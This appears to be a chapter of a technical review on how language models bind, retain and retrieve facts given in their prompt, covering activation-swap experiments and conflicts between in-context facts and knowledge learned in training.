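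A made-up example shows why no choice of strength can undo the effect of averaging. Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, and the score for "Pepper" should rise by 10 at one token and not at all at the others. Averaging raises it by 0.5 at every token, which is too little to produce the name where it belongs. Multiplying by 20 restores the rise of 10 at that token but also adds 10 at the other 19, so the model repeats the name.

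A fixed push towards one word also can't let a model draw a conclusion from a fact. Answering "Is my dog called Max?" requires comparing Max with Pepper, and the right answer contains neither name. On balanced yes/no questions, the unmodified models scored 50% without the fact, because they always answered "No", and 94% with the fact in the prompt. Adding the stored shift never raised the score above 50%. In the larger model, it made "Yes" more likely by about the same amount whether or not "Yes" was correct.

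If the explanation is right, content that has the same effect on every question should survive the averaging better. Broad preferences, such as being vegetarian, partly carried over. On a scale from −1 to 1 for how well recommendations suited the user, the stored shift raised the average by 0.20 in the smaller model and 0.11 in the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the preference was in the prompt. This only weakly supports the explanation, because the effect failed the test that Jumle had registered in advance. Doubling the strength of the shift made many replies incoherent.

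Jumle describes the account as an interpretation that fits the results, not a proof. The experiment made two changes at once, averaging the effect of the fact and adding that average at every position. Adding the shift only where the name belongs might avoid the loops, but the software would then have to find that place for each new question, which attention does when the fact is in the prompt.

The choice of late layers also matters, because an earlier sweep on Qwen3.5-2B found fact-specific effects only in the last five layers. The lookback results suggest that, in the middle layers, much of what a fact adds at later positions may be pointers, which have no matching address in a new conversation. This could explain the sweep's result, but nobody has tested it here.

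## Swapping activations: how the model picks one fact among many

Jumle's prompts mention only one dog, and most of the restaurant stories that Prakash and colleagues wrote contain just two drinks. Longer lists of similar facts are harder. "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contain the same words, so a model that kept only the words could not work out who loves pie. The model must also keep the link between each person and the right food, which researchers call binding.

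### A shared label for things that belong together

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that the model marks each pair with an abstract label called a binding ID. In one prompt, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand, and the question is which city Bob lives in. Under this hypothesis, the vectors at "Alice" and "France" both carry the label 0, and the vectors at "Bob" and "Thailand" both carry the label 1, whatever the names and countries are. The model would then answer by finding the country whose label matches Bob's.

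They tested this mostly on LLaMA-30B, an early Meta model, by replacing the vectors at one position in all layers at once while holding the rest of the context fixed. If the vectors at "France" contain only a country and a label, replacing them with the vectors at the first country in another prompt should make the model place Alice in that country, and it did. When they replaced the vectors at both "Alice" and "France", the model answered correctly about the new person and had no clear answer about Alice.

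Feng and Steinhardt tested whether the label was just the token's location in the text by changing a vector's apparent location without changing the vector. This is possible because LLaMA uses rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position. Swapping the apparent locations of the two names, or of the two countries, barely affected the answers, so the label must be part of the vectors themselves.

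They then tested whether the label is simply added to the content:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the vector at the name when person $e$ is in pair $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ is the vector at country $a$ in that pair. The terms $f_E$ and $f_A$ represent the content, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ represent the label. The name and the country share a label in the sense that the model matches $b_E(k)$ with $b_A(k)$, though these two vectors may differ.

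If the formula is right, subtracting the average vector at the first country from the average vector at the second should cancel the content and leave $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. Adding it at "France" and subtracting it at "Thailand" should swap the two countries' labels, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok. The table gives the share of answers that were correct according to the original text. The score compares only the two cities, so random guessing would give 0.5.

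| Labels exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Swapping one set of labels reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. The labels also carried over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, label differences measured on sentences about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on the country task, compared with 0.88 for differences measured on the country task itself and 0.31 for random vectors.

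Labels only work if they are far enough apart. In LLaMA-13B, Feng and Steinhardt erased the difference between two pairs' labels and added new labels. Accuracy was near 50% when the new labels were close together and recovered when they were far apart, even for combinations well outside the range of the original labels.

Binding can also work differently. In a multiple-choice task, another model, Tulu-13B, seemed to store each option's letter directly at the end of that option's text. Replacing the vectors at those positions with ones from a prompt where the letters were swapped was enough to change the answer, even though the option words and their order were the same.

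### What the label encodes

Later work suggests the label is mainly an order number, much like the ordering IDs in the lookback mechanism. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) identifies a small set of directions that mostly encode order and determine which items the model treats as bound.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, tested whether models track a person's place in the prompt by the order of names or of facts. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Zhou asked three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters about people like Carol and compared the state at the last prompt token with typical states for each place in a list. In at least 96% of cases, that state was closer to the typical state for second place than for third, so these models track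 the order of facts rather than names.

When a text gives several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live, one number isn't enough to identify a fact. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* reports that in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the vector at each city encodes which person and which relation the city belongs to. Plotted along two directions, these vectors form a grid. Shifting a vector by one cell lowered the score of the original answer and raised the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell.

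### Three ways to find the answer

Feng and Steinhardt worked with two or three pairs. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used lists of up to 20 groups and found that order alone no longer explained the answers. They describe three mechanisms, which differ in what the answer position holds just before the model retrieves the answer:

- In the positional mechanism, it holds the group's place in the list, such as "second", and the model takes the answer from that group.
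- In the lexical mechanism, it holds the word that the question asks about, such as "Ann", and the model retrieves what goes with that word.
- In the reflexive mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer word itself, which the model follows to that word in the list.

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts for which swapping one activation vector makes each mechanism lead to a different word. The original prompt is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves, and its answer is pie. They copied the vector at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the original one.

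| Mechanism | What the copied vector holds | Answer from the original list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "The second pair" | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |

If the swap has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied vector might already contain the word itself, not just a pointer to it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word missing from the original list, such as "cod". A vector that contained the word should make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer would have nothing to point to in the original list. In Gemma 2 2B, swapping at the last layer before retrieval did not make the model output the missing word, but swapping one layer later did. The vector therefore holds first a pointer and then the word, as in the restaurant stories.

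### Why the model needs a pointer to the answer

Causal masking rules out the lexical mechanism for some questions, even though it seems more direct than the reflexive one. For "What does Tim love?", the vector at "tea" can include "Tim", because "Tim" comes first. The model can then find "tea" by matching the name in the question. For "Who loves tea?", the answer is "Tim", which comes before "tea", so the vector at "Tim" can't include "tea" and the model has no match to find there.

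The model works around this by storing a pointer to "Tim" at "tea" in the list. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model copies the pointer there from the earlier "tea". It then copies the pointer from the question to the answer position, where it follows the pointer to "Tim".

Attention-blocking experiments on Gemma 2 2B support this account. In a task about objects in boxes, Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked questions whose answer comes first in its pair. Accuracy fell to 6% when, in layers 8 to 12, they stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. For questions whose answer comes last, accuracy was still 90% when they blocked attention from the key word to all the listed items in every layer. The lexical mechanism needs only the key word, which is already in the question.

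### How the three combine in a list of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the main swap on nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two of the ten tasks, and two of the smaller models on all ten. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the information the model uses to find the answer gathers at the last token in layers 16 to 18.

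When the copied vector pointed to the first or last group, the model almost always followed the positional mechanism. For groups in the middle of a 20-group list, the positional mechanism explained only about 20% of the answers. Many other answers came from groups near the one the vector pointed to, as if the model encoded the position only roughly. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were much more precise. The reflexive mechanism mattered most when the answer came first in its group, and the lexical mechanism mattered most when the answer came last.

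The number of groups matters more than the length of the text. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to the length of a 20-group list, the results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists.

They summarised the pattern in a formula for the score of the candidate answer in group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

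The positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ respectively. The positional term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also get some of the score. The curve's width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the other two terms each raise the score of a single group. The weights $w$ and the width $\sigma$ are fitted to the model's behaviour.

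On one task with Gemma 2 2B, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's own (1 means identical). When the positional term favoured only one group, the similarity fell to 0.85. Using that sharp positional term alone scored 0.44, slightly worse than giving every group the same probability (0.50), because it often gives a high probability to the wrong answer. The paper's main result of "95% agreement" compares averages over 150 swaps, and only among the candidate answers in the list, so it doesn't mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

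### When the fact is there but its label is blurred

A blurred order label need not cause mistakes, because the mechanisms point to different groups only as a result of the swap. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism and one of the others point to the same group, the model consistently gave that group's answer. The blur matters when the other signals are missing. If the copied vector referred to a person or food that was not in the original list, the model fell back on order, and its answers scattered around the group that the positional mechanism pointed to.

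The model still retained the facts in the middle of the list. When the copied vector identified a person from a middle group, or pointed to that group's answer, the score for the right word rose sharply. A model can therefore retain a fact and its link to the right person, but still retrieve a neighbouring fact because it relies on an imprecise order label.

Zhou offers a geometric explanation for the blur. For lists of four facts, Zhou measured the average change in the state at the last prompt token when the question moves from one fact to another. Adding this change to the state in a new list, with new names and foods, made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84.1% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 53.9% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36.2%. Random changes almost never did so. In lists of up to eight facts, the states for later facts lay closer together. The closer a fact's state was to its nearest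 neighbour, the less reliably the added change selected that fact. This fits Feng and Steinhardt's finding that the model confuses labels that are close together.

Evidence from ordinary mistakes is more mixed. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists of names and tasks, followed by 256 tokens of filler, and asked for one person's task. In seven models, a name's place in the list helped to predict whether the answer would be wrong, while the overlap between the names' vectors added almost nothing to the prediction. But wrong answers came from neighbouring pairs no more often than chance, whereas blurred order labels should make such errors more common. The models also did best on early pairs, and their accuracy did not recover at the end of the list. Ravulapalli and Chadha note that the filler might explain the missing recovery,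 but they did not test this.

They also show why recall scores alone can't reveal whether a model has lost a fact. Suppose it retains the fact with probability $s$, finds a retained fact with probability $a$, and otherwise guesses correctly with probability $b$. The share of correct answers is then

$$p = b + (1-b)\,s\,a.$$

If $b$ is 0.04, a score of 52% could mean that the model retains half the facts and always finds them, or that it retains all of them and finds only half. Swaps can help tell these cases apart.

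### Facts stored where the model does not look for them

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, studied Qwen3-32B on descriptions of several characters. A probe could read each character's trait almost perfectly from the tokens describing that character. It could also read the previous character's trait from the same tokens, because the model encodes the two traits there in largely separate directions.

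In the list "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", Bob's tokens therefore also contain the information that Alice is tall. Swapping the vectors at Alice's tokens changed the model's answer about whether anyone in the list was tall, but swapping the vectors at Bob's tokens had almost no effect. The model does use the extra copy, since similar swaps influenced its answer to "Who came after Alice?"

The model mainly looks up a fact at the words that state it, so sentences that put two facts on one word are hard. Bogdan and Lindsey tested models on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance on who does what. Most models had near-perfect scores when each fact had its own sentence. Two leading models from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly handled the combined sentences, so this is not a fixed limit of language models.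 How these two models do it is unknown, because outside researchers can't inspect the models' activations.

### Other designs and less artificial text

The balance between the three mechanisms depends on the model's architecture. All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested use rotary position encoding in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra (*Shifting Mechanisms*, 2026) repeated the swaps on 22 models, including nine that vary the encoding between layers, such as Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. Among answers that one of the three mechanisms explained, the positional mechanism had the largest share in all 13 models with uniform encoding, but in none of the other nine. Its share ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma 4.

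These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared small models that other researchers had trained with the same settings. In one, half of the layers could attend only to nearby tokens, and the layers that could attend to the whole text had no position encoding. A probe identified an item's place in the list with 82.7% accuracy in this model and 94.8% in the uniform design. A probe for the object paired with the item was about 99% accurate in both.

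The change made the model worse at one task and better at another. When the prompt contained four similar keys, sharing two of their four words, and asked for the value of one, the model with uniform encoding was right 84.6% of the time and the mixed design 57.4%. When the task was to return all the values for one key, the mixed design scored 80.8% and the uniform one 35.0%.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from short, repetitive sentences. Gur-Arieh and colleagues got the same pattern when they varied the wording of each fact, but the method was less effective on Zhou's short paragraphs, where facts appear among unrelated sentences. In those paragraphs, the added change selected the intended fact in 44.5% of cases for Qwen, 42.4% for Gemma and 14.0% for Llama. The prompt's format may also matter. Tang and colleagues found a similar dependence on list position when they studied how models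 handle objects removed from boxes, but it largely disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. The pattern changed little at first, even when the text was ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise. At 10,000 tokens, almost no usable order information remained for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. They suggest this could help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts. But they report this test for only one small model and one task, and they chose filler such as "this is a known fact" because it gives the model nothing new to bind. Real documents mention many other people and things, which would compete with the fact in question.

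## Conflict experiments: when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training

In a list of similar facts, an in-context fact competes with its neighbours in the prompt. It can also compete with the model's stored knowledge, and researchers put false statements in prompts to test which source the model uses. If a prompt says that the capital of Poland is Warsaw and the model answers "Warsaw", the answer could have come from the prompt or from the weights. If the prompt says that the capital is London, an answer of "London" must have come from the prompt and "Warsaw" from the weights.

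These experiments are relevant to retention because models sometimes answer "Warsaw" even when the prompt gives a false capital for Poland. When this happens, either the network has lost the false capital by the time it answers, or it still holds it but something else has outweighed it.

### Attention heads on opposite sides

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with every wrong capital to make almost 63,000 prompts. They tested Pythia and GPT-2, two families of older open models. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each name occurs in it. The more often a country occurred, the more often the model gave its real capital. The model also answered with the false capital less often when it was a common name, such as Beijing, than when it was a rare one, such as Palikir. Larger models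 relied more on stored knowledge, though the largest tested had only 2.8 billion parameters.

To find out which attention heads favour which answer, Yu and colleagues applied the logit lens to one head at a time:

$$\Delta_h = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Warsaw}}) \cdot W_O^h z_h.$$

Here $z_h$ is the average of the values that head $h$ collects at the last token, $W_O^h$ is the head's output matrix, and the two $u$ vectors are the parts of the model's output matrix that score "London" and "Warsaw". The head pushes towards the prompt's answer if $\Delta_h$ is positive and towards the stored answer if it is negative.

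Researchers identified a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19 of Pythia-1.4b, which has 24 layers. The unmodified model gave the prompt's capital in 26% of cases and the stored one in 43%. Multiplying the memory head's values by −0.7 raised the prompt's capital to 86.2% and lowered the stored one to 4%. Shifting the model toward stored answers was much harder, since amplifying the memory head raised them only to 50%.

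A negative multiplier makes the head push against "Warsaw" instead of just switching the head off, so the result overstates the head's normal influence. The result still shows that "London" was already among the top candidates, because pushing "Warsaw" down could not otherwise have produced it. The head mostly promotes geographical words, and the same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset of statements about many subjects, where it made both kinds of answer rarer.

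*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin et al., 2024) used prompts built from CounterFact, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small ranked the stored answer (here, Apple) above the prompt's false one (Google) in only 4% of prompts, and Pythia-6.9B did so in 30%. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the false word began to score higher than the stored answer after the fifth layer, and attention blocks contributed more to its lead than feed-forward blocks did.

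Two heads, in the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of all the opposition to the false word. They attend to "Google" and lower its score rather than looking up "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by five, the model gave the stored answer 50% of the time, up from 4%. Doing the same with three heads in Pythia also brought the rate to 50%.

Even when stored knowledge prevails, the heads that suppress the in-context fact have to read it first. They may not be responding to its falsehood at all. Earlier researchers had found that these two heads suppress copying, and the false word is what the model would copy in these prompts.

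### What a replication changed

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and confirmed the main pattern in both models, but also found problems with the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model knew, but the true word was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 statements.

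More than half of the prompts were about cars or computers, and most of these concerned which company makes a product whose name begins with the company's name, such as the Honda Aviator. The "stored" answer is then a word in the prompt, so the model can get it by copying. Amplifying the two heads in GPT-2 small made the true word win more often than the false one in only three subject areas: cars, computers, and internet and telecoms.

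The repeated sentence had an even larger effect. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, GPT-2 small gave the stored answer in 49.8% of cases with no intervention, compared with 5% on their corrected set of the original prompts. In this small model, then, much of the apparent reliance on the prompt was a tendency to complete a repeated sentence.

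In the question format, amplifying the two heads cut false answers from 2,171 to 175 but raised true answers only from 2,158 to 2,751. Most of the false answers were replaced by other words, not by the true answer. This supports the view of Ortu and colleagues that the heads suppress the prompt's word without retrieving the stored one.

In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one head that strongly favoured the false word. Switching it off, or amplifying the two heads that most favoured the true word, raised the share of stored answers only from 15% to at most 22%. They suggest that newer models may spread this function over more heads, or that the logit lens may fail to find the relevant ones.

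### Removing heads and recovering the prompt's answer

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced the order in which the last token of a prompt gathers information in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They blocked attention from that token to one part of the prompt at a time. The token first collected what the question asks for (a capital), then the country, and then, in the second half of the network, the candidate answers. When the model was about to give the answer it learned in training, blocking attention to the false capital made that answer more likely, and blocking attention to the country's name in the false statement made it less likely. The model had therefore retrieved the real capital through that mention of the country.

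Jin and colleagues then located the heads responsible by changing one head's output while holding all the others fixed. Like Yu and colleagues, they use the term "memory heads" for heads that favour the stored answer. They call heads that favour the prompt "context heads". Both kinds are in middle and late layers. To remove a head, Jin and colleagues set its output to zero.

They measured the usage rate, the share of all answers that match the stored capital or the prompt's capital. They included only questions that a model could answer correctly without the false statement. The table gives averages over eight models with up to 13 billion parameters.

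| Heads removed | Answer counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context heads | Stored capital | 49.7% | 93.7% |
| Memory heads | Capital in the prompt | 50.3% | 88.8% |

Jin and colleagues report gains of 44.0 percentage points for stored answers and 38.5 for the prompt's answers. The gain for stored answers is far larger than in the experiment by Yu and colleagues, probably because removing the heads that carry the prompt's answer works better than amplifying one memory head.

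These heads were less tied to one subject than the head in Pythia-1.4b. After finding them on questions about capitals, Jin and colleagues tested them on other relations. With the context heads removed, LLaMA-2-7B gave its stored answer 73.7% of the time on questions about official languages, up from 18.8%, but GPT-2 XL rose only from 37.2% to 50.9% on questions about which country something belongs to. Jin and colleagues did not test how removing the heads affects a model's other abilities.

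One of their results bears directly on retention. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite the one-sentence false statements as longer passages, and LLaMA-2-7B then gave the false capital in only 4.0% of cases. When they removed the memory heads, it gave the false capital in 73.4% of cases. Removing heads adds no information about the prompt, so in most of these cases the false capital must already have been available before the removal, and the memory heads had kept the model from giving it as the answer.

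### Do the late layers lose the answer?

Yuan and colleagues argue that contextual information degrades near the end of the network. Their evidence begins with their logit-lens curves, in which V-information rises and then levels off or falls. They interpret the fall as a sign of this degradation.

The curves alone don't show that the fact is lost, because Yuan and colleagues drew them only from questions that the models answered correctly. The right word therefore still ranked first after the last layer. With the logit lens, V-information changes from layer to layer exactly as the average log probability of the right word does, so the falling curves show that the models became less confident in that word. For example, if its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, V-information drops by 0.58 bits, but the answer stays the same.

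The rise is hard to interpret too, because the lens can miss information in earlier layers. When Dotsinski and colleagues applied the lens to Llama 3.1 8B, they saw almost no sign of either answer in the first 15 layers, and about half of each answer's final score appeared in the last layer. The lens is exact at the last layer, so a fall towards the end is at least a real change in what the model would output.

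Yuan and colleagues' accuracy figures are better evidence because they also cover questions that the models got wrong. They tried two ways to reduce the influence of the late layers. In early exit, the model takes its answer from an intermediate layer and skips the rest. In their own method, CaLE, they multiply the vectors at one chosen layer by a constant, here five. Later blocks normalise their input, so their outputs don't grow in proportion. These blocks therefore contribute less to the final sum, but they aren't skipped as in early exit.

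The table gives the percentage of exact answers by Llama 2 7B on CounterFact. A fact is "known" if the model can supply it without the passage, and "unknown" otherwise. The last row shows results for context-aware decoding, which changes only how the software chooses the next word, not the network itself.

| Method | All facts | Unknown facts | Known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 54.32 | 42.53 | 90.90 |
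| Early exit | 70.76 | 66.47 | 86.86 |
| Amplifying one layer | 74.98 | 69.62 | 91.30 |
| Context-aware decoding | 63.67 | 57.92 | 79.51 |

Early exit raises accuracy on unknown facts by 24 points. So for at least 24% of these facts, the right word ranks first at the chosen layer, but later layers override it with another word. Early exit also makes the model slightly less accurate on known facts, which means the late layers are useful too.

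It is less clear what overrides the right word. The passages in this test are true, despite the CounterFact dataset's name, because Yuan and colleagues did not use its false alternatives. The passage therefore agrees with the model's memory when the model knows the fact, and when it doesn't, there is no correct memory to conflict with the passage, though the model may have a wrong guess. The model may also assign a higher probability to a reasonable continuation that doesn't match the expected word, which an exact-match score counts as an error.

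Context-aware decoding offers a clue about whether the right word is gone. The software runs the model with and without the passage and computes

$$s(y) = 1.5\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid \text{passage, question}) - 0.5\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid \text{question}),$$

then picks the word $y$ with the highest score. This boosts words that the passage has made more likely. It uses only the final outputs, yet it raises accuracy on unknown facts from 42.53% to 57.92%. In many of the cases where the model gives a wrong answer, then, the passage's effect is still visible in the scores after the last layer. The right word has lost its lead without disappearing.

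To test a genuine conflict, Yuan and colleagues used NQ-Swap, a set of questions paired with passages in which other researchers had replaced the right answer with a random name. A model that follows the passage should give the replacement. Amplifying a layer raised the share of replacement answers from 53.73% to 63.83% in Llama 2 7B and from 47.27% to 63.03% in Gemma 2 9B. These gains are smaller than the one on CounterFact, and another method, which strengthens individual neurons, did slightly better on Gemma, with 65.01%.

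Yuan and colleagues tried every candidate layer on 500 validation examples and kept the one with the highest accuracy. They measured the results on separate test questions, so luck in the selection can't explain gains of this size. However, the layer where an intervention helps most on one dataset may not be the layer that contains the most information about the prompt. For Llama 2 7B, the best layer was 25 on CounterFact, 22 on two other datasets and 15 on NQ-Swap.

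That last number fits poorly with the idea that information peaks late and then decays. Yuan and colleagues could also choose a layer without labelled answers, by finding the one whose predictions change most when the passage is present. On NQ-Swap, this method picked layer 26 of 32, where amplification helped only half as much (58.78%). The best layer for intervening in a real conflict was thus well before the one where the passage had its largest visible effect, perhaps because intervening there weakens the later blocks that bring in the stored answer.

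They also amplified a layer's attention and feed-forward outputs separately, and neither change helped much. So their experiments show that late layers can displace the right word, but not which component does it.

### Lost by the heads or drowned out by feed-forward blocks

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. Models sometimes contradict these documents even when the documents are accurate. In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) attribute such errors to two model components. They analysed these errors in answers and summaries by Llama 2 7B, separately scoring the model's use of the documents and its use of stored knowledge.

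For each attention head, the first score takes the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most and compares them with the new token $t$. In the notation used for the residual stream, the two scores are

$$E = \cos\!\big(\bar{h}^{L}_{\text{attended}},\, h^{L}_t\big), \qquad P^{\ell} = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(h_t^{\ell-1} + a_t^{\ell}) \,\|\, q(h_t^{\ell})\big).$$

$E$ is the similarity between the average final-layer vector of the attended tokens and the final-layer vector of the new token. $P^{\ell}$ measures how much the feed-forward block in layer $\ell$ changes the predictions. Here $q$ stands for the probabilities from the logit lens, and JSD measures the difference between two probability distributions.

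In responses that contradicted or went beyond the documents, $E$ was lower for 1,006 of the model's 1,024 heads, and $P$ was higher in the late layers. The heads with the largest gaps tended to be copying heads. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads sometimes miss the relevant text, but that more often the model loses what they retrieved, while late feed-forward blocks add too much stored knowledge.

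The score $E$ doesn't support so strong a conclusion. It compares the documents with the final vector of the word that the model produced, so it tends to be low when the model writes something unlike the documents for any reason. $P$ is not specific to stored knowledge either, because a feed-forward block can also change the predictions by processing information that attention has just brought in from the document.

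Sun and colleagues did intervene in the model, adding noise to the attention of the copying heads and amplifying the late feed-forward blocks. Faithful responses were less likely after either change than after the same change to other heads or blocks. This shows that faithful responses depend on these components, but not that the same components fail when the model makes an error on its own. Their method for correcting errors, which strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward blocks, comes closer to testing this. GPT-4o rated the resulting responses as somewhat more truthful.

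The experiments on capitals suggest a different role for the feed-forward blocks. When Jin and colleagues disabled these blocks in GPT-2 XL, removing the early ones had a large effect and removing the late ones had almost none. Attention heads delivered both the capital learned in training and the false one from the prompt. Both accounts may be right for the tasks they describe, since recalling a capital city is very different from writing a summary. But late feed-forward blocks don't overwrite the prompt in every model and task.

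Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, found that strong feed-forward activity can be a sign that a citation is correct. They had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, write long reports from up to 15 documents and cite a source for each statement. They then measured $\lVert m_t^{\ell} \rVert$, the length of the vector that each feed-forward block adds at the token giving the source's number. They chose this measure over the logit lens, which they consider unreliable for this purpose. In both models, these vectors were longer when the citation was correct.

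Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model is checking the document against what it learned in training. Vector length can't confirm this because it measures how much a block changed the state, not what the block added. The difference is also only a correlation, based on 301 citations by the smaller model and 572 by the larger one. Another language model judged which citations were correct, and its judgments agreed fairly well with those of human assessors.

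The evidence is even less clear on whether the updates from the feed-forward and attention blocks should align. In the smaller model, they aligned more closely when the citation was correct. In the larger model, the result depended on which of three classifiers the researchers used, because each relied on different features.

These results show that a strong feed-forward update is not always stored knowledge displacing the prompt, although the earlier work could be read that way. They don't refute Sun and colleagues, who looked at all the words in a response rather than at source numbers, because a model can state a fact correctly from memory and attach the wrong source to it.

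### When newer models follow the prompt

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, approaches the question from the outside, by querying larger and more recent models and recording their answers. Earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about how stubborn models are. In one study from 2021, models kept their stored answer about 47% of the time, and in another from 2024 they followed the prompt about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata argues that such studies often can't be compared, because different things decide the outcome in three situations:

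- When the prompt simply contains one document, the quality of the document matters most.
- When the model's own answer and a conflicting document are both in play, it matters most how well the model knows the fact.
- When the task specifies which source to use, the instruction decides.

The test used 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, each with a one-sentence false "document". Jeripity Venkata first let the model answer the question, then presented the false sentence as a new source that contradicted its answer. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. "Obscure" and "famous" are the bottom and top thirds of the questions by the subject's Wikipedia page views. The last column comes from a separate set of 100 questions.

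| Model | Document alone | After its own answer, obscure | After its own answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

With a single document and no other pressure, four of the five models nearly always follow the prompt. The difference between obscure and famous subjects after a model has given its own answer resembles what Yu and colleagues found in Pythia, which was less likely to give a false capital from the prompt when the country appeared often in its training data.

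Part of that difference may reflect what the models know. Without any document, they answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so on many questions they had only a wrong guess, or no answer, for the false sentence to contradict. In a related test, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the false answer in 83.0% of the cases where its own answer had been wrong and in 56.6% of those where it had been right.

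Letting the model answer first also turns the stored fact into an in-context fact, because the answer becomes part of the text. Jin and colleagues found that when the prompt contained both the true and the false capital, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, and it copied the name from the prompt instead of using the country to recall it. The figures measured after a model's own answer may therefore reflect how models choose between two statements in the text as much as the strength of their memory.

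How the earlier answer is presented also matters. When Jeripity Venkata told the models their earlier answer in the same message, Claude adopted the false answer in 94.2% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 98.2%. When the earlier answer appeared in the conversation as the model's own turn, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. The two prompts were also worded slightly differently, so the form of the conversation may not account for all of the drop.

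The false sentences in this test were all of the same plain kind, so the claim about document quality rests on comparisons between older studies. Some of the sentences were also absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

Instructions had the largest effect. Every model gave the false answer essentially every time when told to rely only on the document. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini gave it in 6% to 12% of cases when told to use their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in the prompt. The models can therefore take in the false fact and answer with it, so when they give the answer learned in training instead, that doesn't show they are unable to carry the false fact through their layers.

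The test can't show whether the fact was equally available in both cases, because the instruction came before the document and could have changed the vectors at the false sentence. If the instruction came after the document, causal masking would keep those vectors identical, and any difference in the answers would have to arise at later positions.

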